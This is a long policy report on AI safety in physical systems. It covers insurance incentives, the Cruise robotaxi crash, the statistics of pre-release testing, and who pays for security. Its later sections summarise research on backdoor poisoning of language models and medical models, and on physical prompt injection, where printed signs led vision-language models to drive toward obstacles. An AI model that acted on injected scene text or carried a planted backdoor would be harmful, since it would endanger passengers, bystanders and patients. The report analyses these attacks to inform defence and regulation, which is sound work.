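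Car insurance provides some of the best evidence on whether insurers improve safety. Insurers jointly funded a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout also cites a US study by Jin and Vasserman in which drivers who accepted monitoring for a possible discount became 30% safer. But the evidence is mixed, as he also cites Cohen and Dehejia as finding strong signs of moral hazard from car insurance.

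The US nuclear industry shows how much the type of insurer can affect safety. Operators already had liability insurance when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. Afterwards the industry founded an inspection body and a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Operators must belong to the inspection body to buy the mutual's cover, and the inspection results affect their premiums. Trout finds that mutuals tend to prevent losses better than insurers owned by investors. However, a federal regulator could also revoke an operator's licence, so the improvement in safety was not due to insurance alone.

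According to Trout, several companies already sell cover for small and medium AI failures that affect customers, which makes it harder to argue that the government should intervene there. He concludes that insurance could improve safety most for rare disasters that hurt outsiders, but that insurers will not provide enough of this cover by themselves. Based on conversations with people in the industry, he estimates that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost an AI developer 6–10% of the limit each year. At those rates, $200 million of cover would cost $12–20 million a year, compared with $100,000 to $1 million at typical rates for cyber insurance. He expects that most developers could not find cover above about $500 million.

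He therefore proposes that the law require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for named catastrophes, including failures of critical infrastructure. Ideally they would form a mutual. They could not use a *captive*, an insurance company that covers only its own parent. He thinks requiring many firms to carry around $100 million would achieve little. His argument for the narrower requirement rests mainly on theory and on experience in other industries, since AI has not yet caused such a disaster.

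These conclusions apply only partly to vehicles and medical devices. Car crashes are frequent and usually discovered quickly, so an insurer can compare fleets and raise a dangerous fleet's premium without a special law creating the market. But one software update can change the risk of every car in a fleet at once, which makes past losses a poorer guide to future ones. A rich company can also avoid an outside insurer's scrutiny by using a captive, an insurer it owns. Trout expects Google DeepMind to do this if the law lets it, and Waymo has the same parent company.

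Medical devices vary more in how soon their mistakes come to light. A surgical robot's mistake may be obvious at once, while a missed tumour may lead to a claim years later, after the developer has replaced the model. Trout explains that insurers struggle with such delays because they cannot adjust premiums for carelessness until long after it happened.

### Insurers' retreat from AI in 2026

Many companies have no special AI cover and rely on general liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, July 2026) reported that more US insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use three standard exclusions for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content. Two of them exclude bodily injury and property damage. Depending on how the policy defines generative AI, the exclusion might apply to a language model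 that advises a plant's operators but not to a simple model that detects faulty pumps.

By September, the insurance market was split over AI cover, with no clear standard. Policies that did not mention AI could lead to disputes over claims, according to a think-tank report covered in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that in November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most businesses had not checked their cover.

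Excluding AI from insurance policies can make some firms more careful. When a policy covers AI without mentioning it, the insurer may bear the risk without having priced or inspected it, and the firm has little reason to reduce it. A wealthy firm that loses this cover must pay for accidents itself, which should make it more careful, but a small supplier may go bankrupt after an accident and leave the victims without compensation. Small suppliers would be better covered by a separate policy whose price depends on how careful they are. Trout expects more insurers to exclude AI from existing policies and sell the cover separately. Until they do, a regulator should not assume that liability insurance gives the supplier any reason to make its AI safer.

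### What Cruise lost after its crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise told reporters about the collision but not about the dragging. Its staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day, and the two sides later disagreed about how much of the video the officials had seen. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff had relied on the video to show the dragging and had not pointed it out themselves, and that internet problems may have interrupted the video.

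On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, saying it wanted to rebuild public trust. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company cut about a quarter of its staff. A year later General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

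Cruise's fines were tiny by comparison, totaling about $2.1 million. It paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal vehicle-safety agency and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over a false report. The press reported that it settled with the pedestrian for $8–12 million. The suspension mattered far more because it ended the company's driverless business in its most important market.

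Nobody can say how many riders Cruise would have lost without the suspension, because only 22 days passed between the crash and the order. Most of the public also learned about the dragging from the department's announcement, so even the damage to Cruise's reputation depended partly on the regulator. The decision to stop service in other states looks more like a response to public opinion, but Cruise made it just after losing its California permits and while federal officials were investigating. The closure is even harder to attribute to customers or regulators, because General Motors kept funding Cruise for more than a year after the crash and might have given up on an expensive business anyway.

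Concern for its reputation can also lead a firm to hide a failure. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and the case began to reveal poor practices at both companies. Trout writes that owners of other nuclear plants pressed for a settlement to prevent more bad publicity. A regulator can make failures harder to hide by requiring firms to report incidents.

Cruise's name was on the car, which made failures easier to trace to the company. In the pump case, customers might trace only half of all failures to the supplier. The supplier's expected loss of future profit from a failure would then be $30 million instead of $60 million, and the most that a duty could save would rise from $0.6 million to about $1.6 million.

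### A checklist for the remaining gap

A regulator can work through these questions for each kind of failure separately:

1. **Who gets hurt?** If the victims are not the buyers, count only what the buyers themselves would lose and what the victims could recover from the supplier.
2. **Can buyers tell which product is safer, and can they switch?** If not, they are unlikely to reward extra care.
3. **Would customers learn who caused a failure?** If they would learn it only from a regulator, the loss of reputation depends on that regulator having the power to investigate and publish.
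4. **Does an outside insurer cover this harm and charge careful firms less?** A captive, an exclusion or a policy that does not mention AI is weak evidence of pressure to take care.
5. **How much would the supplier lose in total?** Add the expected losses from lawsuits, customers and existing penalties, without counting the same money twice. If the total is well below the harm, estimate how much more care would be worth buying, and compare the saving with the cost of a duty.

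## Technical faults: what testing before release can and cannot show

A developer can fix only the technical faults it finds, and some of the most dangerous faults are so rare that no practical amount of testing would reveal them. A regulator that wants proof of safety before release needs to know what testing can and cannot prove.

### How trained models fail without an attacker

A model learns patterns from training examples and tends to work best on inputs that resemble those examples. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in use. For example, a model trained on pump readings from mild winters may misinterpret readings from the first hard frost. *Drift* is a shift that builds up over time, such as when pumps age or a utility replaces its sensors while the model stays the same.

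Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at the US vehicle-safety agency NHTSA, describes a crash of this kind in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said that a faulty model had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where this one ended. The car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, had detected the bus correctly, but the model discarded that reading. Cummings warns that a fleet could have similar problems after moving to a city with different buses.

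A developer can collect more pictures of articulated buses, but rare events are harder to prepare for. Even a huge data set may contain only one or two examples of a particular hazard, and nobody can list every hazard in advance.

Recent robot experiments show how much performance can fall when conditions change. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The models attempted 40 simulated tasks, first under normal conditions and then with one of 22 disturbances, such as a partly blocked camera, motion blur or a delayed command. Each disturbance came in three strengths, and the goal of the task never changed. Across 93,800 runs, the models completed 79–97% of tasks under normal conditions but only 40–63% with disturbances.

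Scores under normal conditions poorly predicted scores under disturbance. Two models both completed 95% of tasks under normal conditions, but with disturbances one fell to 57% and the other to 50%. Mild tests could also fail to show how a model would perform under stronger disturbance. One model kept 61% of its normal success rate under mild motion blur, 29% under medium blur and 2% under strong blur, while another kept about 68% at all three levels. In *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), which tested two models, changing the robot's starting position had little effect at some settings but reduced one model's score to zero at another.

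The results also depend on which changes the testers think of. An earlier set of tests, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), found the models most sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position. According to *AnyCamVLA* (2026), camera changes cut success in those tests from over 90% to below 30%, because such models tend to fit the viewpoints in their training data too closely. Changes to the instructions reduced success much less. But when Chen and colleagues added distracting text to the instructions, two of their seven models failed almost every task. One of the two had kept about two-thirds of its normal success rate under the other instruction changes.

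These simulations are good for finding weaknesses, but a factory owner cannot use them to predict how often a robot will fail. Chen and colleagues gave all 22 disturbances equal weight, but a real factory might have frequent glare and almost no delayed commands. A failed task is also not necessarily an accident.

### One fault in every copy

Copies of a model have the same faults, so the same conditions can make them all fail together. Human errors are mostly independent. If one driver misjudges a bus, the driver in the next street probably won't.

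Suppose 1,000 drivers each independently have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a certain mistake each day. On average one of them makes it each day, and more than five do so on fewer than one day in a thousand. If the drivers are replaced by 1,000 copies of a model that fails only in weather that occurs one day in 1,000, the average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 copies fail on the same day. If each failure caused a crash, a city's ambulances could cope with one a day much more easily than with 1,000 in one day.

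Cummings describes a small real case in which 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the company's remote-operations centre and caused a massive traffic jam. A lost signal triggered the failure, not a model error, but the cars all stopped because they depended on the same connection.

Shared faults also weaken the threat of lawsuits. The supplier in the invented pump case has assets of $80 million, so it could pay for a failure that cost one town $10 million. It could not pay the full $200 million if the same fault did equal damage in twenty towns. An insurer that covered many of those towns would face all of their claims at once.

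When copies of software are identical, a developer who understands a fault can correct it in all of them. This is an advantage over human drivers, who cannot all be retrained overnight. But until the developer finds the fault, every copy still has it.

An operator can reduce this danger by using models from several suppliers, if the models fail in different ways. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a blocked camera view cut all seven models' success rates to 23–44% of normal, so a second supplier's model would have been little protection. It would have helped more against distracting instructions, because five of the seven models kept at least 60% of their normal success rates.

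### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a diagnostic model reads 300 scans that contain tumours and misses none. Its true miss rate, *p*, may still be above zero. The chance of missing none is (1 − *p*)^300, which is below 5% if *p* is more than about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%.

The same method works for any reasonably large number of trials, *n*. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

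p ≈ 3/n

If a test on 300 scans with tumours produces no misses, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at about 1% (3 divided by 300). A hospital group that reads 20,000 such scans each year therefore could not rule out 200 missed tumours a year. A single miss in the test would have raised the upper bound to about 1.6%.

Only trials in which a fault could occur help to estimate how often it does. If one patient in 100 has a tumour, the developer needs scans from about 30,000 patients to obtain 300 with tumours. If only 15 of those 300 have a metal implant, the test rules out only miss rates above about 18% for people with implants.

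The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 scans come from three hospitals, and whether the model works depends on the hospital's scanner. For that problem the developer has run something closer to three trials than 300. Even if the three hospitals are a random sample, success at all of them leaves open the possibility that the model fails at up to 63% of hospitals. (With so few trials the rule of three is too rough, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

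The less a developer tests, the more easily it can report "no failures in testing." A system that misses nothing in 30 scans could still have a miss rate of about 10%. Buyers and regulators should ask how many trials the developer ran and how it chose them. A regulator that sets a numerical limit should apply it to the upper bound on the failure rate, because a limit on observed failures would reward small tests.

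### Why road deaths need so many miles

Traffic deaths are far rarer per mile driven than missed tumours are per scan. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates that the US had 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that.

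*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, used this argument to show that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. At the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the test would require 275 million miles of driving, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

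Even this is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its own failure rate, or to show that it was safer than human drivers:

| What the fleet must show with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries | Miles needed for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
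| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is the distance needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%. Such an estimate requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The distance in the third row would give the fleet an 80% chance of passing the test. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, they would need 215 billion miles.

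A large improvement is easier to prove. At the 2026 death rate, a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than average would need to drive about 620 million miles to have a better than 80% chance of showing that it was safer than average, according to an exact version of the calculation.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By June 2026 its successor, Waymo, had driven 271 million miles with no human driver, which is enough to compare serious crashes. Human drivers in the same areas have about 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, so a fleet with no such crashes could show after about 14 million miles that it was no worse. Waymo reports about 95% fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes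 an independent study that also found a lower crash rate. But Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths alone.

Miles driven are good evidence of safety only for the conditions in which the cars drove them. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a system-safety mailing list, noted that a driverless fleet must face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers in the comparison. Waymo adjusts its comparison for where its cars drive, but it leaves out freeways and the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, so the comparison provides little evidence about safety on a snowy freeway. Quartz (2026) also reported analysts' concern that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

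The mileage argument can also support releasing a system before anyone has proved it safe, because waiting for proof can lead to more deaths. Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that releasing cars marginally safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But test-driving before release cannot show whether a new fleet will cause slightly fewer or slightly more deaths than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock proposed pilot studies and scheduled safety reviews, with requirements that change as evidence comes in.

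### What an update does to earlier evidence

These calculations assume that the system stays the same throughout the test. Suppose a fleet drives 240 million miles without a death, but the developer releases a new software version every 10 million miles. The latest version has driven only 10 million miles. By the rule of three, those miles rule out only rates above 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 29 times the current US average.

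The other 230 million miles are still useful evidence, because the new version probably shares most of its software with the old ones, but how much they should count is a matter of judgement. If an engineer counts each old mile as half a new one, the fleet has the equivalent of 125 million miles and the upper bound is 2.4 deaths per 100 million. If she counts each old mile as a tenth of a new one, the bound rises to 9.1. She cannot tell from the mileage alone which weight is right, since a small change to a trained model can have large effects.

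Waymo's published crash comparison combines miles from all its software releases. The company says that recent miles make up most of the total and that dividing the record into shorter periods would weaken the statistics. The combined record measures the software's average performance, so the latest release could be better or worse. Waymo uses internal approval criteria and a safety case to decide whether a new release is ready.

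A developer could stop updating its software to gather clearer evidence, but vehicles with known faults would stay on the road. A rule that required full retesting after every change could have the same effect, because the developer might postpone small repairs to avoid the cost. Testing each new version on every past failure and a fixed set of difficult scenarios costs much less. This will catch many old faults that return, but it may miss a new one the update introduced.

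### Remedies and their limits

Simulation lets developers test rare events without waiting for them to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But crashes caused by people are a poor test for mistakes that people rarely make, such as phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. A simulation also contains only the hazards that its designers included, and it may not reproduce rain or glare accurately.

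*Redundancy* means having a second component that can do the job if the first fails. If two sensors each fail on one trip in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on one trip in a million. But if a tenth of each sensor's failures come from heavy snow, which disables both, then both fail on about one trip in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

The system also has to use its second component. Tarraf (2019), in *Our Future Lies in Making AI Robust and Verifiable*, discusses the flight-control software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. The plane had two sensors measuring the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but the software appears to have responded to only one. Cruise's car had a sensor that detected the bus, but its software discarded the reading. An extra sensor can help a great deal when designers use it properly. In *LIBERO-Plus*, robots with a wrist camera coped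 better with changes of viewpoint than robots that relied on an outside camera.

Developers can also state operating limits, such as city streets without snow, so that tests need to cover fewer conditions. These limits protect people only if the system or its operator detects when conditions fall outside them. Drift makes this difficult. For example, a software update may slightly change the images from a hospital's scanner, while the scanner remains on the diagnostic model's list of approved equipment.

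Finally, a system can switch to a safe state when it cannot resolve a problem. For a car this usually means stopping, which is not always safe. In June 2022 a Cruise robotaxi stopped halfway through a left turn because it had wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn, and the other car hit it. Cummings also notes that stopped robotaxis can block roads for hours and keep out emergency vehicles. A pump that stops may cut off a town's water, so the utility needs another way to run it, such as manual control by trained staff.

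### Which faults a developer will look for

All these precautions cost money, so developers must choose which faults to look for. They have good reason to look for faults that customers often notice and blame on them, such as false alarms, but less reason to look for faults that are rare, slow to do harm or dangerous mainly to bystanders. They may also neglect drift, because it appears after the sale and may go unnoticed unless someone compares the model's outputs with what later happened.

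Phantom braking has features of both groups. Drivers notice it and know who made the car, and by May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models. But when it leads to a rear-end collision, people in the car behind may also be hurt. Cummings writes that experts at first blamed such crashes on human drivers who followed too closely. A manufacturer that expects other drivers to take the blame has less reason to look for a fault in its software.

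In the invented pump case, suppose the supplier can spend $1 million a year to find and prevent either of two faults. The first causes false alarms, which cost the supplier $4 million a year in technical support and lost renewals, so it will pay to prevent them. The second has a 1% chance each year of causing a failure that does $200 million of harm, so preventing it would avoid an expected $2 million of harm a year. But the supplier acts as if the failure would do only $40 million of harm, so it expects to save $400,000 a year and will not spend the $1 million.

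Delay gives the supplier even less reason to look for the second fault. If claims would take ten years to reach the supplier, and it discounts future costs by 10% a year, the $400,000 is equivalent to only about $154,000 today. A duty to look for this fault could be worth up to $1 million a year to the public, minus the cost of enforcing it.

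## Poisoned training data and outside attacks: who has reason to pay for defence

The rare pump fault in the last example had a steady 1% chance of causing a failure each year because nobody was trying to trigger it. An attacker looks for a system's weakest point and can look for another after the supplier fixes it. Past failure rates are therefore a poor guide to future attacks, and clean test results are less reassuring than for ordinary faults.

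### How little poison a model needs

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which its developer may notice. A *backdoor* is harder to find. The attacker plants training examples that pair an unusual feature, the *trigger*, with the behaviour the attacker wants. The trained model then behaves normally until the trigger appears. A diagnostic model with a backdoor could find the tumours in all 300 test scans and still miss every tumour in scans that contain the trigger. The rule of three does not cover this risk, because it applies only when the test scans resemble those in use.

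Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, the developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, each pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish.

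With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text but only 0.00016% of the largest model's, so success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their percentage. The team found the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, a later stage that uses much less data. They trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed.

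Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and subtly wrong advice about a pump might take more documents. The researchers also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training developers do before release, though further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor in a related experiment. They put the documents into the training data themselves, but a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

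In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, researchers simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by inserting medical misinformation written by AI, according to NYU Langone, the hospital where they work. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medically harmful output. Standard benchmarks did not reveal which models were poisoned, so a hospital that compared benchmark scores before buying would have learned nothing about the danger.

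The team also built a screening method that checks a model's statements against a *knowledge graph*, a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, so about 8% would still get through. The 91.9% figure does not show how many correct statements the method would wrongly flag. Its main advantage is that a hospital could run it on cheap hardware without seeing the training data.

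AI trained on medical images may also be vulnerable. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* and report that 100 to 500 poisoned images were enough for an attack to succeed in laboratory tests, though many of those tests used ordinary photographs rather than scans. They consider insiders the most likely attackers, because radiology technicians and data analysts can add records as part of their jobs. The eight attack scenarios in the review are hypothetical.

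### Altered signs, false signals and written commands

The stop-sign stickers described earlier fooled research models, but cars on sale are harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models against published methods of hiding signs from them. Of 30 combinations of method, sign and car, 28 had no effect and two worked reliably, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average in the papers that introduced the methods was 51.6%.

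One reason may be that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. Suppose a car checks for a stop sign ten times, independently, and an alteration to the sign makes each check fail 90% of the time. The car misses the sign only if all ten checks fail, which happens 35% of the time. A fake sign, however, needs only one false detection to be registered. If each check has a 10% chance of detecting the fake sign, the car will register it at least once 65% of the time. A manufacturer that tested only attacks that hide signs could therefore underestimate the risk from fake ones.

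An attacker can create false sensor signals without using a visible object, for example by sending light into a lidar so that it records points where nothing stands, or by feeding a pump controller a false pressure reading. A second sensor helps less against an attacker than against ordinary faults, because an attacker who knows about both can try to fool them at the same time.

A newer kind of attack uses written words placed where a robot's camera will see them. Some robots rely on a *vision-language model*, which takes in images and text and produces a description or a plan in words. Such a model can mistake words in the scene for an instruction from its user, an error known as *prompt injection*. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a small robotic vehicle that had another vehicle directly in front of it. Without a sign, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly chose to drive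 on in about 4% of trials. With a printed sign that suggested going ahead, the rate was 88% when the sign was on the other vehicle and 93% when it stood nearby. For a second model, InternVL, the rate rose from 17% without a sign to 54% with the sign on the other vehicle and 42% with it nearby. GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned the risk of a collision but then treated the sign as evidence that moving was safe.

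Later experiments found the same weakness in other settings. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026), attacks on a ground vehicle with a camera succeeded in more than 80% of trials, even though the attacker did not know what the user had asked the model to do. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested attacks on 12 models for wearable devices, including Gemini 3 Flash. The attacks worked especially well when the model had to make a judgement or give directions, and their success depended partly on how well the attack text suited the scene.

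Models differ widely in how they handle such text. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed misleading notes in view of an object-sorting robot. The attack almost never worked unless the model's reasoning mentioned the note, but models often mentioned a note without following it. A buyer could therefore reduce the risk by choosing a model that reads such notes without following them.

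A model that reads text more accurately can be easier to attack. Burbano and colleagues think their signs carried over to new images better with GPT-4o than with InternVL because GPT-4o recognises text more accurately. Samarakoon and colleagues tried masking all text as one of their defences, but this would make a robot miss real warnings. A driverless car needs to read a temporary road-closure sign even though it cannot check who put it there.

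All of these were demonstrations by researchers. Burbano and colleagues could test their signs on the target models beforehand, and they used general-purpose models not adapted for driving. The July 2026 intrusions into water systems were real attacks, but they did not depend on AI.

### Who can prevent an attack, and who pays for it

Security spending often depends less on the technology than on who bears the loss. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compares cash machine fraud in different countries. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

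Anderson expects trouble wherever the party that can protect a system is not the party that suffers when it fails. AI in physical systems often fits that description:

| Attack | Who can best prevent it | Who else gets hurt | The preventer's reason to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | The developer and its data suppliers | Patients, or households that lose water | Weak, because few victims will discover the cause |
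| Altered or fake road sign | The firm that develops the driving software | Passengers and other road users | Strong if the firm also runs the cars under its own name |
| Written command to a robot | The developer and the integrator | Workers and passers-by | Uncertain, because each can blame the other |
| Intrusion into a plant's controls | The operator and its equipment suppliers | Households and businesses | Moderate for the operator, which pays for repairs but keeps its customers |

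Firms pay to defend themselves against attacks that would hurt them directly. A developer has good reason to stop thieves from copying its models, and a utility has good reason to stop criminals from locking its billing system. Some of this spending also protects the public, since the network controls that protect billing may also keep a saboteur away from the pumps. But a firm will neglect defences that mainly help others. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers, but hardly $1 to stop those computers from being used to attack Amazon.

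### When one firm's defence protects another

Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, analysed what happens when a firm's risk depends on precautions taken by others. Their main example is airline baggage. An airline that inspects its own passengers' bags gains less from doing so because it can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that does not inspect.

AI developers and operators can be in the same position when they share data. Suppose two water utilities pool their maintenance records to train one pump model. Each can spend $1.2 million a year to check its records and keep intruders out. A utility that doesn't has a 10% chance each year of letting in poisoned records. The shared model would then fail at both utilities and cost each of them $10 million. A second poisoning in the same year would do no further harm.

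If neither utility defends itself, the chance that at least one lets in poisoned data is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Each utility's expected loss is then $1.9 million a year. The table shows each utility's yearly cost, including defence and expected harm.

| | B defends | B does not defend |
|---|---|---|
| **A defends** | A: $1.2 million; B: $1.2 million | A: $2.2 million; B: $1.0 million |
| **A does not defend** | A: $1.0 million; B: $2.2 million | A: $1.9 million; B: $1.9 million |

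Utility A saves money by not defending, whatever B does. It pays $1.0 million instead of $1.2 million if B defends, and $1.9 million instead of $2.2 million if B does not. B faces the same choice, so neither defends and each loses $1.9 million a year. Each would be $700,000 a year better off if both defended. They don't because A's defence would save B about $1 million a year, and A receives none of that saving.

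If defence cost $950,000 instead of $1.2 million, A would defend if it expected B to, since going without would cost it $1 million. If it expected B not to, A would pay $1.95 million with defence and $1.9 million without, so it would not defend. Kunreuther and Heal find that identical firms often face two stable outcomes like these, in which either everyone invests or nobody does. An industry association might be able to move the utilities to the outcome where both defend, because each will want to defend once it trusts the other to. At $1.2 million, trust is not enough, and a rule would need inspections, because either utility could save $200,000 by skipping defence while the other paid for it.

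Each utility has less reason to pay for defence as more unprotected utilities join the pool. With 20 undefended utilities already in it, another utility's defence would reduce its own expected loss by only about $120,000 a year, because poisoned data would probably still get in through one of the others.

Making a careless utility pay for its partner's losses could help. If B defends, A will too, as long as it expects to pay for B's loss in more than one in five of the poisonings that enter through A. That requires someone to trace the poisoned data to its source. In a working paper on the same problem, Kunreuther and Heal conclude that insurance and liability will not necessarily produce an efficient result, and that regulation, taxes or coordination through industry associations may be needed.

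Some security spending harms others by diverting attacks to them. A burglar alarm can send the thief next door, and a well-guarded plant may lead an attacker to choose a weaker one. Firms may then spend too much on such defences. The argument for a duty is stronger for checks on shared data, which protect everyone who uses the model, than for defences that divert attacks.

### Why poisoned data is hard to trace

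A household that sues over a pump model trained on poisoned data has to show that the poisoning, rather than an ordinary fault, caused the model's bad advice, and that the developer should have kept the poisoned data out. To recover damages from the person who poisoned the data, the household also has to find them.

Even the developer may struggle to trace poisoned training examples. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, explain that developers of large models usually do not keep the *gradients*, which record how training examples changed the model. Testing the influence of millions of examples one by one would take too much computing, and attackers design poisoned examples to look harmless.

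Gao and colleagues built a method for tracing harmful outputs from models that help programmers write code to poisoned training files. When a user reports a harmful output, a language model summarises what makes it unsafe, a search finds training files with similar code, and the language model checks each of those files for the same unsafe logic. In most of the experiments, the method had to find 20 poisoned files among about 80,000 clean ones, and they report high accuracy. Narrowing the search first is important because a tool that wrongly flagged even 1% of the clean files would produce 800 false alarms.

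Tracing is easier when a system looks up documents as it answers, since the poisoned text may still be in its database. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that one method classified texts in such systems with more than 97% accuracy.

These methods weaken the claim that nobody can trace poisoning, but they help a victim only if someone notices the harm and the developer has kept its data. Gao and colleagues also assume that the model was clean before fine-tuning. Their method identifies the poisoned files but not who planted them. For example, the false pump readings may have come from a contractor's account that an intruder was using.

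Poisoning is also hard to detect and trace in health care. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect it, and sometimes years. These are expert judgements, since the scenarios have not occurred. Privacy rules make hospitals reluctant to compare records across many patients, although this may be the only way to get evidence for a lawsuit. The rules do allow some security monitoring, so Abtahi and colleagues regard this as a practical difficulty, not an absolute bar. Hospitals that train a model together without exchanging patient records would find it even harder to tell which of them had introduced the poison.

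The law can hold several people responsible once the facts are known. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024), a survey of self-driving technology, cites legal scholars who argue that a person who deliberately manipulates an AI system's data may have to pay for the damage. Product liability may also apply if a system is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. But an attacker may be abroad, unknown or unable to pay, and the developer can argue that the attacker caused the harm. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Viljoen and colleagues (2018) concluded that some attacks are more likely than others to lead to liability, and urged engineers to design systems so that investigators can work out what happened.

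An altered road sign usually leaves better evidence than poisoned data, because the sign may still be there and the car's cameras may have recorded it. This difference can greatly affect how much a supplier spends on care. In the invented pump case, the supplier spent $1.4 million when victims had an even chance of suing successfully. If poisoning caused the failures and that chance fell to one in four, the supplier would spend nothing, because even the first dollar of care would reduce its expected damages by no more than a dollar.

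### Reporting flaws and fixing them

Attackers also use ordinary software flaws to reach a model or the machine it controls. A researcher who discovers a flaw can tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish the details, a practice called *coordinated disclosure*. The planned publication gives the maker a reason to act, because customers will learn about the flaw. But attackers will learn about it too, and any operator that has not installed the repair becomes an easier target.

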